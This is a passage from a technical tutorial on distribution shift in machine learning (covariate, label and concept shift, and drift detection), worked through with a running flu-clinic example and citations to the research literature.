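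Their proofs assume that the weights have an upper limit. This assumption fails if, for example, the inputs follow a normal distribution that is wider in deployment than in training, because the weights then grow without limit in the tails. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for unbounded weights.

### Many inputs and neural networks

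Weighting reduces the effective sample size by a larger factor as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the clinic recorded ten independent yes/no features, each of which went from 30% to 60%. The average squared weight would be 1.43 to the tenth power, or about 35, so 1,000 records would have an effective sample size of only 28. This would be true even if nine of the ten features had nothing to do with flu.

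Jiao and colleagues therefore train a neural network to condense the inputs into a few features that predict the label, and compute the weights from those features alone. Their upper bound on the excess error shrinks with the number of examples n in proportion to

n^(−β/(2β + d))

where d is the number of condensed features and β measures how smooth the relevant functions are. Without condensing, the number of raw inputs p takes the place of d. If β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with five features, and about 2^52 times as much with 100 raw inputs. On six datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

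The bound assumes that the condensed features keep all the information in the inputs about the label. If the network dropped fever, the chance of flu given the remaining features would rise from 31% to 52%, so covariate shift would no longer hold for the features, although it held for the original inputs.

It is also unclear whether importance weights affect the result at all in large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly influenced predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, networks trained with different weights classified about the same share of images as dogs. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off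 units during training, did not.

Weights matter to a simple model because it has to make some mistakes, and the weights determine which mistakes are penalized most. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves no mistakes to trade off. For linear classifiers on separable data, earlier work had proved that gradient descent converges on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the points lie, which the weights do not change. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect that Byrd and Lipton had observed.

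The networks became insensitive to the weights because they fitted the training labels exactly, even when Byrd and Lipton had deliberately flipped 5% of them. A network that has memorised wrong labels has not found the true P(y|x), so this result does not support Storkey. The effect of the weights can also take a long time to fade. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. The weights may therefore still matter under ordinary fine-tuning.

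Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class rather than by input, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about covariate shift. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, reproduced the fading and added a test of covariate shift. The networks had to tell animals from vehicles while the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, changed. All the networks, including one trained without any shift, scored about 50%, no better than guessing, so the test cannot show whether weighting helps. Jiao and colleagues report more encouraging results, but there is still little direct evidence on weighting by input in very large networks.

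### Selection that depends only on the inputs

Covariate shift often arises from the way people collect training data. With v = 1 again marking the selected cases, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of labels among them:

P(y|x, v = 1) = P(v = 1|x, y) P(y|x) / P(v = 1|x)

If selection depends only on x, then P(v = 1|x, y) equals P(v = 1|x). These terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so P(y|x) is the same in the training set as in the population. Only the distribution of inputs differs, and the importance weight is P(v = 1) / P(v = 1|x).

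The clinic's numbers could have arisen if 60% of its patients had a fever all along, but busy nurses completed records for only 20% of feverish patients and 70% of the others. Completed records would then make up 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 40% of the total, and 30% of them would be for feverish patients. The weights are 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 for feverish patients and 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.571 for the others, as before.

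A lender sees defaults only on the loans it approved, but if it keeps the rejected applications, it can still estimate these weights by training a classifier on all applications to predict approval. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that the predicted probabilities have to be accurate, and that some popular methods push them towards 0 or 1. Since the weight is inversely proportional to the probability, estimating a 5% chance of approval as 1% makes the weight five times too large.

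If the lender rejects everyone below a fixed score, those applicants have zero chance of approval, so there is no overlap for them. If loan officers also relied on an unrecorded interview, selection depended on more than x. Approved applicants may then default less often than rejected applicants with the same recorded inputs, so P(y|x) in the training set would differ from P(y|x) in the population.

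Selection can cause only some covariate shifts. It only removes cases, so any input in the training set must also be possible in the population. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the "support condition". Weighting needs the reverse, that any input possible in the population could also appear in the training set. A dataset can satisfy either condition without the other.

### A boundary that should not move

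Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example in which covariate shift seems to change the best possible classifier. In training, the single numerical input is normally distributed around −1.5 for one class and around 1.5 for the other. In deployment, the second distribution has moved to 0.5. They say that P(y|x) is unchanged, but they also show the optimal boundary between the classes moving to the left.

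Under the 0/1 loss, the optimal boundary between two classes lies where they are equally likely, at P(y = 1|x) = 50%. If P(y|x) stays the same at every input, the optimal boundary cannot move.

To see what has changed, suppose that the classes are equally common and that both distributions have a variance of 0.5, the value in the paper's first example. If each distribution still contains exactly one class after the move, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

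| Input x | P(y = 1\|x) in training | P(y = 1\|x) in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2% | 12% |
| −0.5 | 5% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 98% |

The boundary moves from 0 to −0.5 only because P(y|x) has changed. By the definitions used here, that is concept shift. Importance weights would not correct it, because weighting the training data leaves the 50% point at 0. A classifier with its boundary there would have an error rate of 12.8% in deployment, compared with 7.9% for the best classifier.

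If we instead hold P(y|x) fixed, as the text of the example requires, the boundary stays at 0. The distribution around 0.5 then no longer consists of a single class, since about 26% of its cases belong to the other one. Covariate shift can change the best classifier only if the classifiers we can choose from exclude the one that is best at every input, as they did when the clinic had to treat all its patients alike.

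## Label shift, when only the class frequencies change

Suppose an epidemic doubles the share of the clinic's patients who have flu, from 31% to 62%. Flu still causes a fever in 77.4% of cases, and 8.7% of patients without flu still have one. In symbols, this label shift means:

P_dep(y) ≠ P_train(y) and P_dep(x|y) = P_train(x|y)

Multiplying the new class frequencies by the old fever rates gives the new joint distribution:

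| | Flu | No flu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fever** | 0.480 | 0.033 | 0.513 |
| **No fever** | 0.140 | 0.347 | 0.487 |
| **Total** | 0.620 | 0.380 | 1.000 |

A feverish patient now has flu with probability 0.480 / 0.513 = 93.6%, up from 80%. For a patient without a fever, the probability has risen from 10% to 28.75%.

As Fawcett and Flach argued, the label shift assumption suits problems in which the label causes the inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which changes how many people have pneumonia but presumably not what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather forecasting as a case where the assumption makes no sense, because today's atmospheric conditions cause tomorrow's rain.

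### Correcting the predictions

A model trained before the epidemic still gives feverish patients an 80% chance of flu. To correct it, write P(x|y) with Bayes' rule as P(y|x)P(x) / P(y), once for training and once for deployment. Label shift makes the two expressions equal, and solving for the new conditional gives

P_dep(y|x) = [P_dep(y) / P_train(y)] × P_train(y|x) × [P_train(x) / P_dep(x)]

The last factor is the same for every label, so nobody needs to know it. It is enough to multiply each old probability by the ratio w(y) = P_dep(y) / P_train(y) and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

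P_dep(y|x) = w(y) P_train(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P_train(y′|x)

In the clinic, the ratio is 0.62 / 0.31 = 2 for flu and 0.38 / 0.69 = 0.551 for no flu. For a patient with a fever, the products are 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 and 0.551 × 0.20 = 0.11, so the probability of flu is 1.6 / 1.71 = 93.6%. For a patient without a fever, the products are 0.2 and 0.496, so the probability is 28.75%. Both results match the table.

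The best yes/no rule is still "predict flu if fever", although its error has risen from 13% to 17.3%. The best rule would change only if prevalence passed 80%, because most patients without a fever would then have flu too. But a doctor who prescribes an antiviral whenever the chance of flu exceeds 25% should now treat every patient, and could not tell this from the uncorrected model.

Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier, weighting each old example by w(y). This may have little effect on a large neural network, since Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of class weights fades during training. Correcting the classifier's outputs avoids this problem and requires no retraining.

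The correction is exact only if the original probabilities were exact. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) notes that with an approximate model, the formula still produces usable predictions, but they may not be the true deployment probabilities. It proposes a test that compares the corrected and uncorrected predictions as new labels arrive and remains valid however often the results are checked. If the test finds no advantage for the corrected predictions, the correction may be useless, or there may be too few labels to tell.

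### Estimating the new frequencies by repeated correction

In the middle of an epidemic, the clinic can count fevers but does not yet know how many patients have flu. To correct its predictions it needs the new prevalence, and the obvious way to estimate prevalence is to average the corrected predictions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, get out of this circle by going round it repeatedly:

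1. Start with the class frequencies in the training data.
2. Correct every new patient's probabilities as if the current frequencies were right.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and go back to step 2 until they stop changing.

With 51.3% of patients feverish, the clinic's estimates develop as follows:

| Round | Assumed prevalence | P(flu\|fever) | P(flu\|no fever) | Average |
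|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 45.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 88.3% | 17.4% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 91.2% | 22.3% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 92.4% | 25.2% | 59.7% |
| 5 | 59.7% | 92.9% | 26.8% | 60.7% |

By the tenth round, the average is within 0.1 percentage points of 62%. Correcting and averaging from 62% gives 62% again, which is why *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) presents the method as solving a fixed-point equation.

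The procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when one variable is unobserved, here the new patients' labels. Each round makes the observed inputs more probable under the estimated frequencies, until no further improvement is possible. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the frequencies, so it is concave and any local maximum is also the global maximum. EM should therefore not get stuck at a merely local maximum here, although Saerens and colleagues warn that it could.

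### Estimating them from the confusion matrix

The other method needs only the classifier's decisions, not its probabilities. A confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Under label shift, the rule "predict flu if fever" still flags 77.4% of flu patients and 8.7% of the others, so if p is the new prevalence, the share of patients it flags is

0.774p + 0.087(1 − p)

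The rule now flags 51.3% of patients. Solving for p gives (0.513 − 0.087) / (0.774 − 0.087) = 62%. Counting the flagged patients would have undercounted the cases by about a sixth.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to turn the share of positive tests into an estimate of prevalence. *From case counts to probability sampling* notes that it is asymptotically unbiased if the test's characteristics stay constant. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues already described the confusion-matrix method as standard. Lipton and colleagues, who learned of some of this earlier work only after submitting their paper, added error bounds and applied the method to images.

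Their version handles any number of classes and solves for the ratios w(y) directly. Each possible answer of the classifier gives one equation. In the clinic, the coefficients are the four numbers in the original table, because the rule flags exactly the patients with a fever:

0.24 w(flu) + 0.06 w(no flu) = 0.513

0.07 w(flu) + 0.63 w(no flu) = 0.487

The solution is w(flu) = 2 and w(no flu) = 0.551, the ratios used above. The size of the inputs does not matter because the method works with the classifier's answers. In experiments by Lipton and colleagues, an alternative method that compared the inputs themselves could not handle more than about 8,000 examples.

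### What the two methods require

Both methods need P(x|y) to stay fixed and every class in deployment to have occurred in training. For a class absent from training, w(y) would involve division by zero, so new classes require other methods.

The confusion-matrix method also needs an invertible matrix, so that its equations have exactly one solution. With two classes, this means that the classifier must flag the two groups at different rates, but it need not be accurate. Even the backward rule "predict flu if no fever" works. It flags 22.6% of flu patients, 91.3% of the others and 48.7% of everyone during the epidemic, which again gives a prevalence of (0.487 − 0.913) / (0.226 − 0.913) = 62%. A rule that flags nobody gives no information about prevalence.

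A matrix that is only just invertible is not much use either. With 1,000 new patients, sampling error in the share flagged gives the clinic's estimate a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way. If the rule flagged 45% of flu patients and 35% of the others, the margin would be about 30 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this. With high probability, the squared error of the estimated ratios is at most a constant times

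(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² ln n / n + k ln m / m)

where n is the number of labelled training cases, m the number of unlabelled new ones and k the number of classes. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, is close to zero when the classifier can hardly tell some classes apart. ‖w‖, the length of the vector of true ratios, is large when a class is much more common in deployment than in training.

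Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. If the rule flagged only 8% of patients one summer, the formula would give a prevalence of −1%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative ratios with zero. When the classifier cannot separate some classes, they suggest merging those classes or using the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions.

Sometimes no classifier can recover the new class frequencies. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states that the classes' input distributions must be linearly independent, so that no class looks like a mixture of the others. Suppose the clinic wanted to track a third disease that causes a fever in half of its patients. On fever alone, a group of these patients would look exactly like a group in which 60% had flu and 40% had neither disease, so the clinic would have to record another symptom to tell them apart.

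### Why calibration matters for EM

EM uses the model's predicted probabilities, so its estimate can be wrong if they are poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of flu do have flu. An overconfident model might give feverish patients a 95% chance and the others 2%, when the true figures before the epidemic were 80% and 10%. Its decisions are the same as before, so the confusion-matrix method still gives a prevalence of 62%. EM settles at about 53%, because the 2% figure greatly overstates how strongly the absence of a fever counts against flu.

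If the probabilities are reasonably good, EM has the advantage of using more information. A yes/no decision treats a patient with a 51% chance of flu like one with a 99% chance. Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases of each class and tested them on data in which one class made up 20%:

| Dataset | Share estimated by EM | Share estimated by confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy after confusion matrix | Accuracy with true share |
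|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

EM gave the better estimate on two of the three data sets, but correcting at all affected accuracy much more than the choice of method. In another experiment, on artificial data, Saerens and colleagues made the networks worse by shrinking the training set. Averaged over the sizes they tried, EM overestimated the 20% share by 3.3 percentage points, and the confusion-matrix method overestimated it by 6.6. So EM seems to tolerate moderately bad probabilities, though these experiments used small networks and only two classes.

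Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, report that later comparisons also favour EM when data are scarce. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a method that estimates the frequencies more accurately than earlier ones and needs a weaker form of calibration. It also concludes that current ways of adjusting a classifier to the new frequencies are ineffective and not robust. This conclusion seems to conflict with the gains in the table, and suggests that a good estimate of prevalence does not guarantee better predictions for individual patients.

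Correcting for label shift can do slight harm when the class frequencies haven't changed, so Saerens and colleagues first test whether the new frequencies make the observed inputs significantly more probable than the old frequencies do. On artificial data, the test detected the shift in all ten runs at each of eight changed frequencies and found none in the ten runs without a shift. But the test assumes that any shift is label shift. If a neighbouring practice sent over its feverish patients, the test would also indicate a change in the frequency of flu, and the correction would be wrong.

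### Rebalanced training data

Developers often create label shift on purpose. Case-control studies, for example, recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, however rare the disease is. Storkey's example of imbalanced data, in which the model predicts a 90% chance of disease when the actual chance is about 8%, is this kind of label shift. The developer knows the class frequencies in the training data exactly, so if the real prevalence is also known, the correction needs no estimation.

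*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* observes that reweighting data by class always satisfies the label shift assumption, because it doesn't change the distribution within each class. Random sampling within each class also preserves that distribution, apart from sampling error. Removing healthy patients with incomplete records might violate the assumption, since those patients may differ from the other healthy patients.

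If the clinic had trained its model on equal numbers of patients with and without flu, the model would give a feverish patient an 89.9% chance of flu. In an ordinary season, the ratios are 0.31 / 0.5 = 0.62 for flu and 0.69 / 0.5 = 1.38 for no flu, and the corrected chance is 80%. In the epidemic, the ratios are 1.24 and 0.76, and the corrected chance is 93.6%.

Lipton and colleagues recommend balanced training sets for developers who can choose their examples by class but don't know what class frequencies to expect. With two balanced classes, the ratio of a class's new frequency to its training frequency can't exceed 2. If only 1% of the training cases had the disease, the ratio could reach 100, and the estimates would depend heavily on a few records.

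### Frequencies that keep changing

Disease prevalence keeps changing during an epidemic. Online label shift describes this kind of setting, where P(y) can change at every step while P(x|y) stays fixed, and the learner has to adapt using only unlabelled cases.

The confusion-matrix formula can be applied even to a single patient. A patient with a fever gives an estimated prevalence of (1 − 0.087) / 0.687 = 133%, and one without a fever gives −13%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but during the epidemic these estimates average 62%. It is hard to choose how many patients to average over, because a longer window makes the estimate less noisy but more outdated.

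Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, combine running averages over different stretches of the past, so that nobody has to know in advance how fast the frequencies will change. They measure success by dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with a classifier that is corrected with the true frequencies at every step. Over T steps, and leaving aside logarithmic factors and a term that matters only when there is little change, their method keeps the expected regret to the order of

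T^(2/3) V^(1/3)

where V adds up all the changes in the class frequencies from one step to the next. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, again up to logarithmic factors. Per step, the bound is proportional to the cube root of V/T. If the rise from 31% to 62% took eight times as long, the average extra loss allowed by the bound would therefore halve. Some dependence on V is unavoidable: *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that if the frequencies can change without limit, no method can guarantee that its average regret will shrink over time.

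Baby and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with simulated shifts over 1,000 steps and ten new images at each step. An unadapted classifier had an error rate of 16%. Their method reduced this to 10% or 11%, depending on the pattern of change. An older and simpler method, Follow the History, got 11% on both patterns, so most of the improvement came from adapting at all. Both methods still made many more errors than a classifier that knew the true class frequencies, which had an error rate of 5% to 6%.

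Hu and Barria developed an online form of EM that updates its estimate of the class frequencies after each new case. Its estimates diverged from the true frequencies by up to 12% less than those of competing methods, but Hu and Barria also prove that faster adaptation reduces accuracy. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) uses the unlabelled stream to improve the network's features as well as to correct for label shift. The better features helped about as much as the correction did.

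### When the classes themselves look different

P(x|y) often changes with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses. In those that found a link, specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears) fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. If the clinic's specificity fell at that rate during the epidemic, more patients without flu would have a fever, and the confusion-matrix method would estimate prevalence at 64% to 71% instead of 62%.

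The error can be far larger. In 2020, Buss, Prete and colleagues tested blood donors in Manaus for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus to estimate how many people had ever been infected (*Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*). Past infection is the label and the test result is the input. After correcting for the test's errors, they put the share at 52.5% in June. By October only 25.8% of donors tested positive, although a person's label cannot change from infected to never infected. Antibodies had faded, so the test missed more and more past infections.

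With the 84.5% sensitivity that Buss and colleagues had measured in recent mild cases, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the standard formula would put the share of the city infected by October at about 30%. Their own estimate, which allowed for fading antibodies, was 76%. If that is right, the test was by then missing about two in three past infections. The interval around the 76% runs from 67% to 98%, and Buss and colleagues advise caution because the estimate assumes a particular pattern of fading. Even so, most of the city had probably been infected, contrary to the 30% estimate.

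Some methods relax the label shift assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), for example, lets prevalence change differently in each age group. *RLSbench* (2023) tested cases where P(x|y) changes as well. Under severe changes in class frequencies, popular adaptation methods did worse than a classifier with no adaptation, but they did better than that classifier once the classes were balanced during training and the final outputs were reweighted.

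A developer who eventually gets some labels can check whether P(x|y) has changed. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, recommend monitoring recall, the share of positive cases that the model catches, together with specificity. In the clinic's epidemic, accuracy falls from 87% to 82.7% and precision, the share of flagged patients who have flu, rises from 80% to 93.6%. Recall stays at 77.4% and specificity at 91.3%, as they must under label shift. Buss and colleagues made a similar check on their antibody test by taking blood twice from 104 people in São Paulo known to have had COVID-19. Among the 88 who tested positive the first time, the antibody signal halved about every 106 days.

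## Concept shift, when the same input gets a different label

The next winter, flu is less common in the clinic's town, but another illness that causes fever is spreading. Thirty per cent of patients still have a fever, but only 40% of those have flu, down from 80%. Of the patients without a fever, 10% have flu, as before.

| | Flu | No flu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fever** | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
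| **No fever** | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| **Total** | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The error of "predict flu if fever" rises from 13% to 18% + 7% = 25%. The clinic would now make fewer errors if it never predicted flu, since that rule is wrong 19% of the time. Importance weights can't show this, because they change how much each feverish patient in the old data counts, but 80% of those patients still have flu.

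### Strict and loose definitions

Moreno-Torres and colleagues strictly define concept shift as a change in only the relation between cause and effect, so P(x) stays fixed in X→Y problems and P(y) stays fixed in Y→X problems.

In the looser and more common usage, concept shift is any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. The University of Pennsylvania's course notes *Distribution shift*, for example, define it this way.

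The clinic's second illness meets the loose definition of concept shift but not the strict one. Flu causes fever, so the Y→X version of the strict definition applies, and the case fails it because prevalence has fallen from 31% to 19%. The case would meet the X→Y version, since the share of patients with a fever is unchanged. Under the strict definition, it is one of the combinations that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve.

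A small change to the example satisfies the Y→X version. Suppose flu stays at 31% with its usual fever rate, but the second illness raises the fever rate among patients without flu from 8.7% to 52%. A feverish patient again has a 40% chance of flu, but now 60% of all patients have a fever. The rule's error is 43%, and the receptionist could notice the increase in fevers. The strict definition therefore covers both a change that leaves the input distribution the same and one that doubles the number of fevers.

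Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, count all of these cases as concept shift, including the ones where both factors change. They see no reason to think such cases are rare, though they give no count of how often they occur. Their example is an ordinary translation, in which every input moves the same distance in the same direction while the class proportions stay the same. This changes P(x), P(x|y) and P(y|x) together. It is strict concept shift if the label causes the inputs, and an "impossible" case if the inputs cause the label.

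### Real and virtual drift

Researchers who work on data streams use the terms real drift and virtual drift instead. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines real drift as a change in P(y|x), with or without a change in P(x), and virtual drift as a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged. Real drift is therefore concept shift in the loose sense, and virtual drift is covariate shift.

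Label shift does not fit neatly into this pair. Gama and colleagues imagine someone looking for a flat who reads property news. Articles about homes are relevant to this reader, and articles about holiday houses are not. If the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, the same articles get the opposite labels, which is real drift. If a crisis produces more articles about homes, only the class frequencies change, and the survey lists this separately. This separation works as long as the text determines whether an article is relevant, because P(y|x) is then 0 or 1 however many articles of each kind appear. But fever does not determine whether a patient has flu, and the flu epidemic raised P(flu|fever) from 80% to 93.6%, so it was real drift by the survey's definition.

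"Virtual" has also had several meanings. According to Gama and colleagues, Widmer and Kubat first used it for drift caused by an incomplete representation of the data rather than a change in reality. A later author used it for changes in the data that move the decision boundary, and another for changes that do not affect the target concept. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) adds to the confusion by calling real drift "distributional shift", which many people would take to cover every kind of drift.

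### What the inputs cannot reveal

In the winter of the second illness, the clinic's unlabelled records look the same as before, with 30% of patients feverish. A monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect the change, however many patients it covers. Recording more symptoms would help only if their distribution had changed.

Monitoring the model's outputs doesn't get round this. A fixed model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so if P(x) stays the same, the distribution of predictions, confidence scores and anything computed from them stays the same too. The clinic's model is 80% confident when it predicts flu and 90% confident when it predicts no flu:

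| | Patients with fever | Average confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original clinic** | 30% | 87% | 87% |
| **Extra feverish patients from the neighbouring practice** | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| **Second illness, fever rate unchanged** | 30% | 87% | 75% |
| **Second illness, fever rate doubled** | 60% | 84% | 57% |

Average confidence indicates accuracy perfectly under the covariate shift in the second row, but not at all in the two rows below it. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would go off for the neighbouring practice's patients but not for the illness that doubled the error rate.

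Some researchers are nevertheless optimistic about detecting concept shift without labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) calls labels unnecessary for detecting drift, though largely unavoidable for retraining. Its method counts how many inputs fall in the region where the classifier is unsure, and treats a change in that number as a sign that P(y|x) has changed. *STUDD* (2021) trains a second model to imitate the deployed one and checks for growing disagreement between them. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) applies control charts, a tool from factory quality control, and reports more statistical power than earlier methods.

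*Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that these methods all assume the inputs change along with the labels, and that they cannot detect concept drift otherwise. But *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that input drift and concept drift do not always correlate in presence or severity. According to *Request-and-Reverify* (2018), detectors that use a classifier's outputs in place of labels are also prone to false alarms, because noise is hard to tell from a change in distribution.

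Souza and colleagues describe a partial exception. If the classes form separate clusters that move slowly, a learner can follow each cluster from one period to the next, even if the inputs end up looking much as they did at the start. This requires data from the intermediate stages and assumes that each cluster keeps its label as it moves.

### Late and missing labels

With labels, the simplest approach is to track the error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) treats it like the rate of defects in a factory. After i labelled cases with error rate p, the standard error is

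s = √[ p(1 − p) / i ]

DDM records the values of p and s at the point where p + s was lowest. In its usual setting, it issues a warning when the current p + s exceeds the recorded p by two recorded standard errors, and raises a drift alarm at three. If the clinic already had 1,000 labelled patients with an error rate of 13%, the second illness would trigger a warning after about 100 new labelled patients and a drift alarm after about 220. At 40 patients a day, the alarm would come in less than a week, or in nearly three weeks if test results take a fortnight.

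Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such delays in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*. They generated a stream of 100,000 cases with four sudden changes, and reset the model whenever a detector raised an alarm. Accuracy was 81% when labels arrived immediately and 66% when they arrived late, and the late labels also made the model slower to recover after each change. Part of the reason is presumably that late labels can describe the old relation, so a model reset after an alarm may learn from outdated cases. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, a study of a real financial system, also considers the time it takes to put a retrained model into service.

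A rising error rate doesn't show which kind of shift has occurred either. The clinic's error also rose under covariate shift (to 16%) and label shift (to 17.3%). The error rate can also stay level while P(y|x) changes. If the chance of flu fell from 80% to 67% for feverish patients and from 10% to 4.3% for the others, the rule would make more mistakes on feverish patients and fewer on the others, but its overall error would still be 13%. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and correct predictions has changed, as well as the average error.

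Where labels are expensive, a small random sample may be enough. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use one to compute an upper limit on the current error, and hand cases over to people or take stronger measures when the limit is too high. The limit is guaranteed only if the sample is random. If doctors order flu tests only for feverish patients, the results contain no information about the other patients. By a standard bound for a single check, the clinic would need about 300 random labels to be 95% sure that a measured error of 13% meant a true error below 20%. Limits that stay valid under repeated checking need more labels.

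None of this helps if the outcome lies far in the future. Hospitals then sometimes use a surrogate, such as readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. Dolin and colleagues caution that surrogates can become less reliable over time. The relation between the surrogate and the true label can also undergo concept shift.

### Why a conditional distribution is harder to test

Even with plenty of labels, testing for a change in P(y|x) is harder than testing for a change in P(x). To test whether patients' temperatures have changed, the clinic can pool the old and new readings, shuffle them into two groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. This keeps false alarms at the chosen rate whatever the distribution of temperatures.

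Shuffling whole records, with each temperature kept with its diagnosis, tests the joint distribution, so it would also detect a change in the temperatures alone. It is a fair test of concept shift if P(x) is known to be the same. Dolin and colleagues use it on that assumption, but they test for label shift first. In the clinic, the label shift test would detect the fall in prevalence, and only a further comparison within each class would show that the fever rates had also changed.

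When P(x) may have changed too, no test for concept shift works in general. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, call a test valid if its false alarm rate never exceeds a chosen level, such as 5%, for any distribution in which the relation is unchanged. They proved that, with continuous inputs, a test valid at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of detecting a real change, however large. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, extended the proof to the usual case of comparing two samples of fixed size.

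Suppose all the old patients at around 38.5°C had flu and none of the new ones do. Because no two patients have exactly the same temperature, a single unchanged relation between temperature and flu could still have produced both sets of records, if it alternated so rapidly that 38.51°C meant flu and 38.52°C did not. Ben-David and colleagues use the same possibility with their interleaved points.

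Shah and Peters note that the result does not hold for inputs with only a few values. The clinic records fever as yes or no, so it can compare new feverish patients with earlier ones. If four of the next ten have flu, that is good evidence of a change, because at the old rate of 80%, four or fewer would have flu only 0.6% of the time. About 33 patients will include ten with fever, so this comparison needs far fewer labels than DDM. But ten yes/no symptoms make 1,024 combinations, most of which would have too few patients to compare.

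With continuous inputs, one has to assume something about the relation, most naturally smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar chances of each label. The clinic could then sort patients into narrow temperature bands and shuffle within each band. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) examines this approach. If the bands are too wide, a rise in temperatures within a band can look like a change in P(y|x). Lee and colleagues also offer a method that uses importance weights to match one sample's inputs to the other's, then compares the two joint distributions. Its reliability depends on how accurate the weights are.

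I think testing for concept shift is still worthwhile despite the impossibility result, because we can reasonably assume, for example, that flu doesn't depend on hundredths of a degree. Without any assumptions, no monitoring tool can detect every concept shift with a guaranteed false alarm rate.

### Three causes with the same name

P(flu|fever) can fall from 80% to 40% for different reasons. The mechanism may have changed, for instance because a new strain of flu causes fever less often. The old records are then a poor guide to the new strain, and the clinic needs fresh labels.

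An unrecorded factor, which Souza and colleagues call hidden context, may have changed instead. Suppose half of the feverish patients now have the second illness and not flu, while 80% of the other half have flu, so 40% of all feverish patients have flu. If the clinic tested for the second illness, it would find that feverish patients who test negative still have an 80% chance of flu. The old relation holds for those patients, but the mix of inputs has changed, and the old records contain no positive tests to learn from.

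The clinic may instead have redefined the label while its patients stayed the same. If it starts to require a positive laboratory test, and half of the feverish patients it would previously have diagnosed with flu test negative, P(flu|fever) also falls to 40%. The remedy then is to relabel the old records under the new definition, if the clinic kept the samples.

The probabilities alone cannot separate these causes, and the distinction between a changed mechanism and an unrecorded factor is not sharp anyway. The reader who bought a flat has new interests, but a website that knew about the purchase could have treated it as another input.

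### Simulated concept shift

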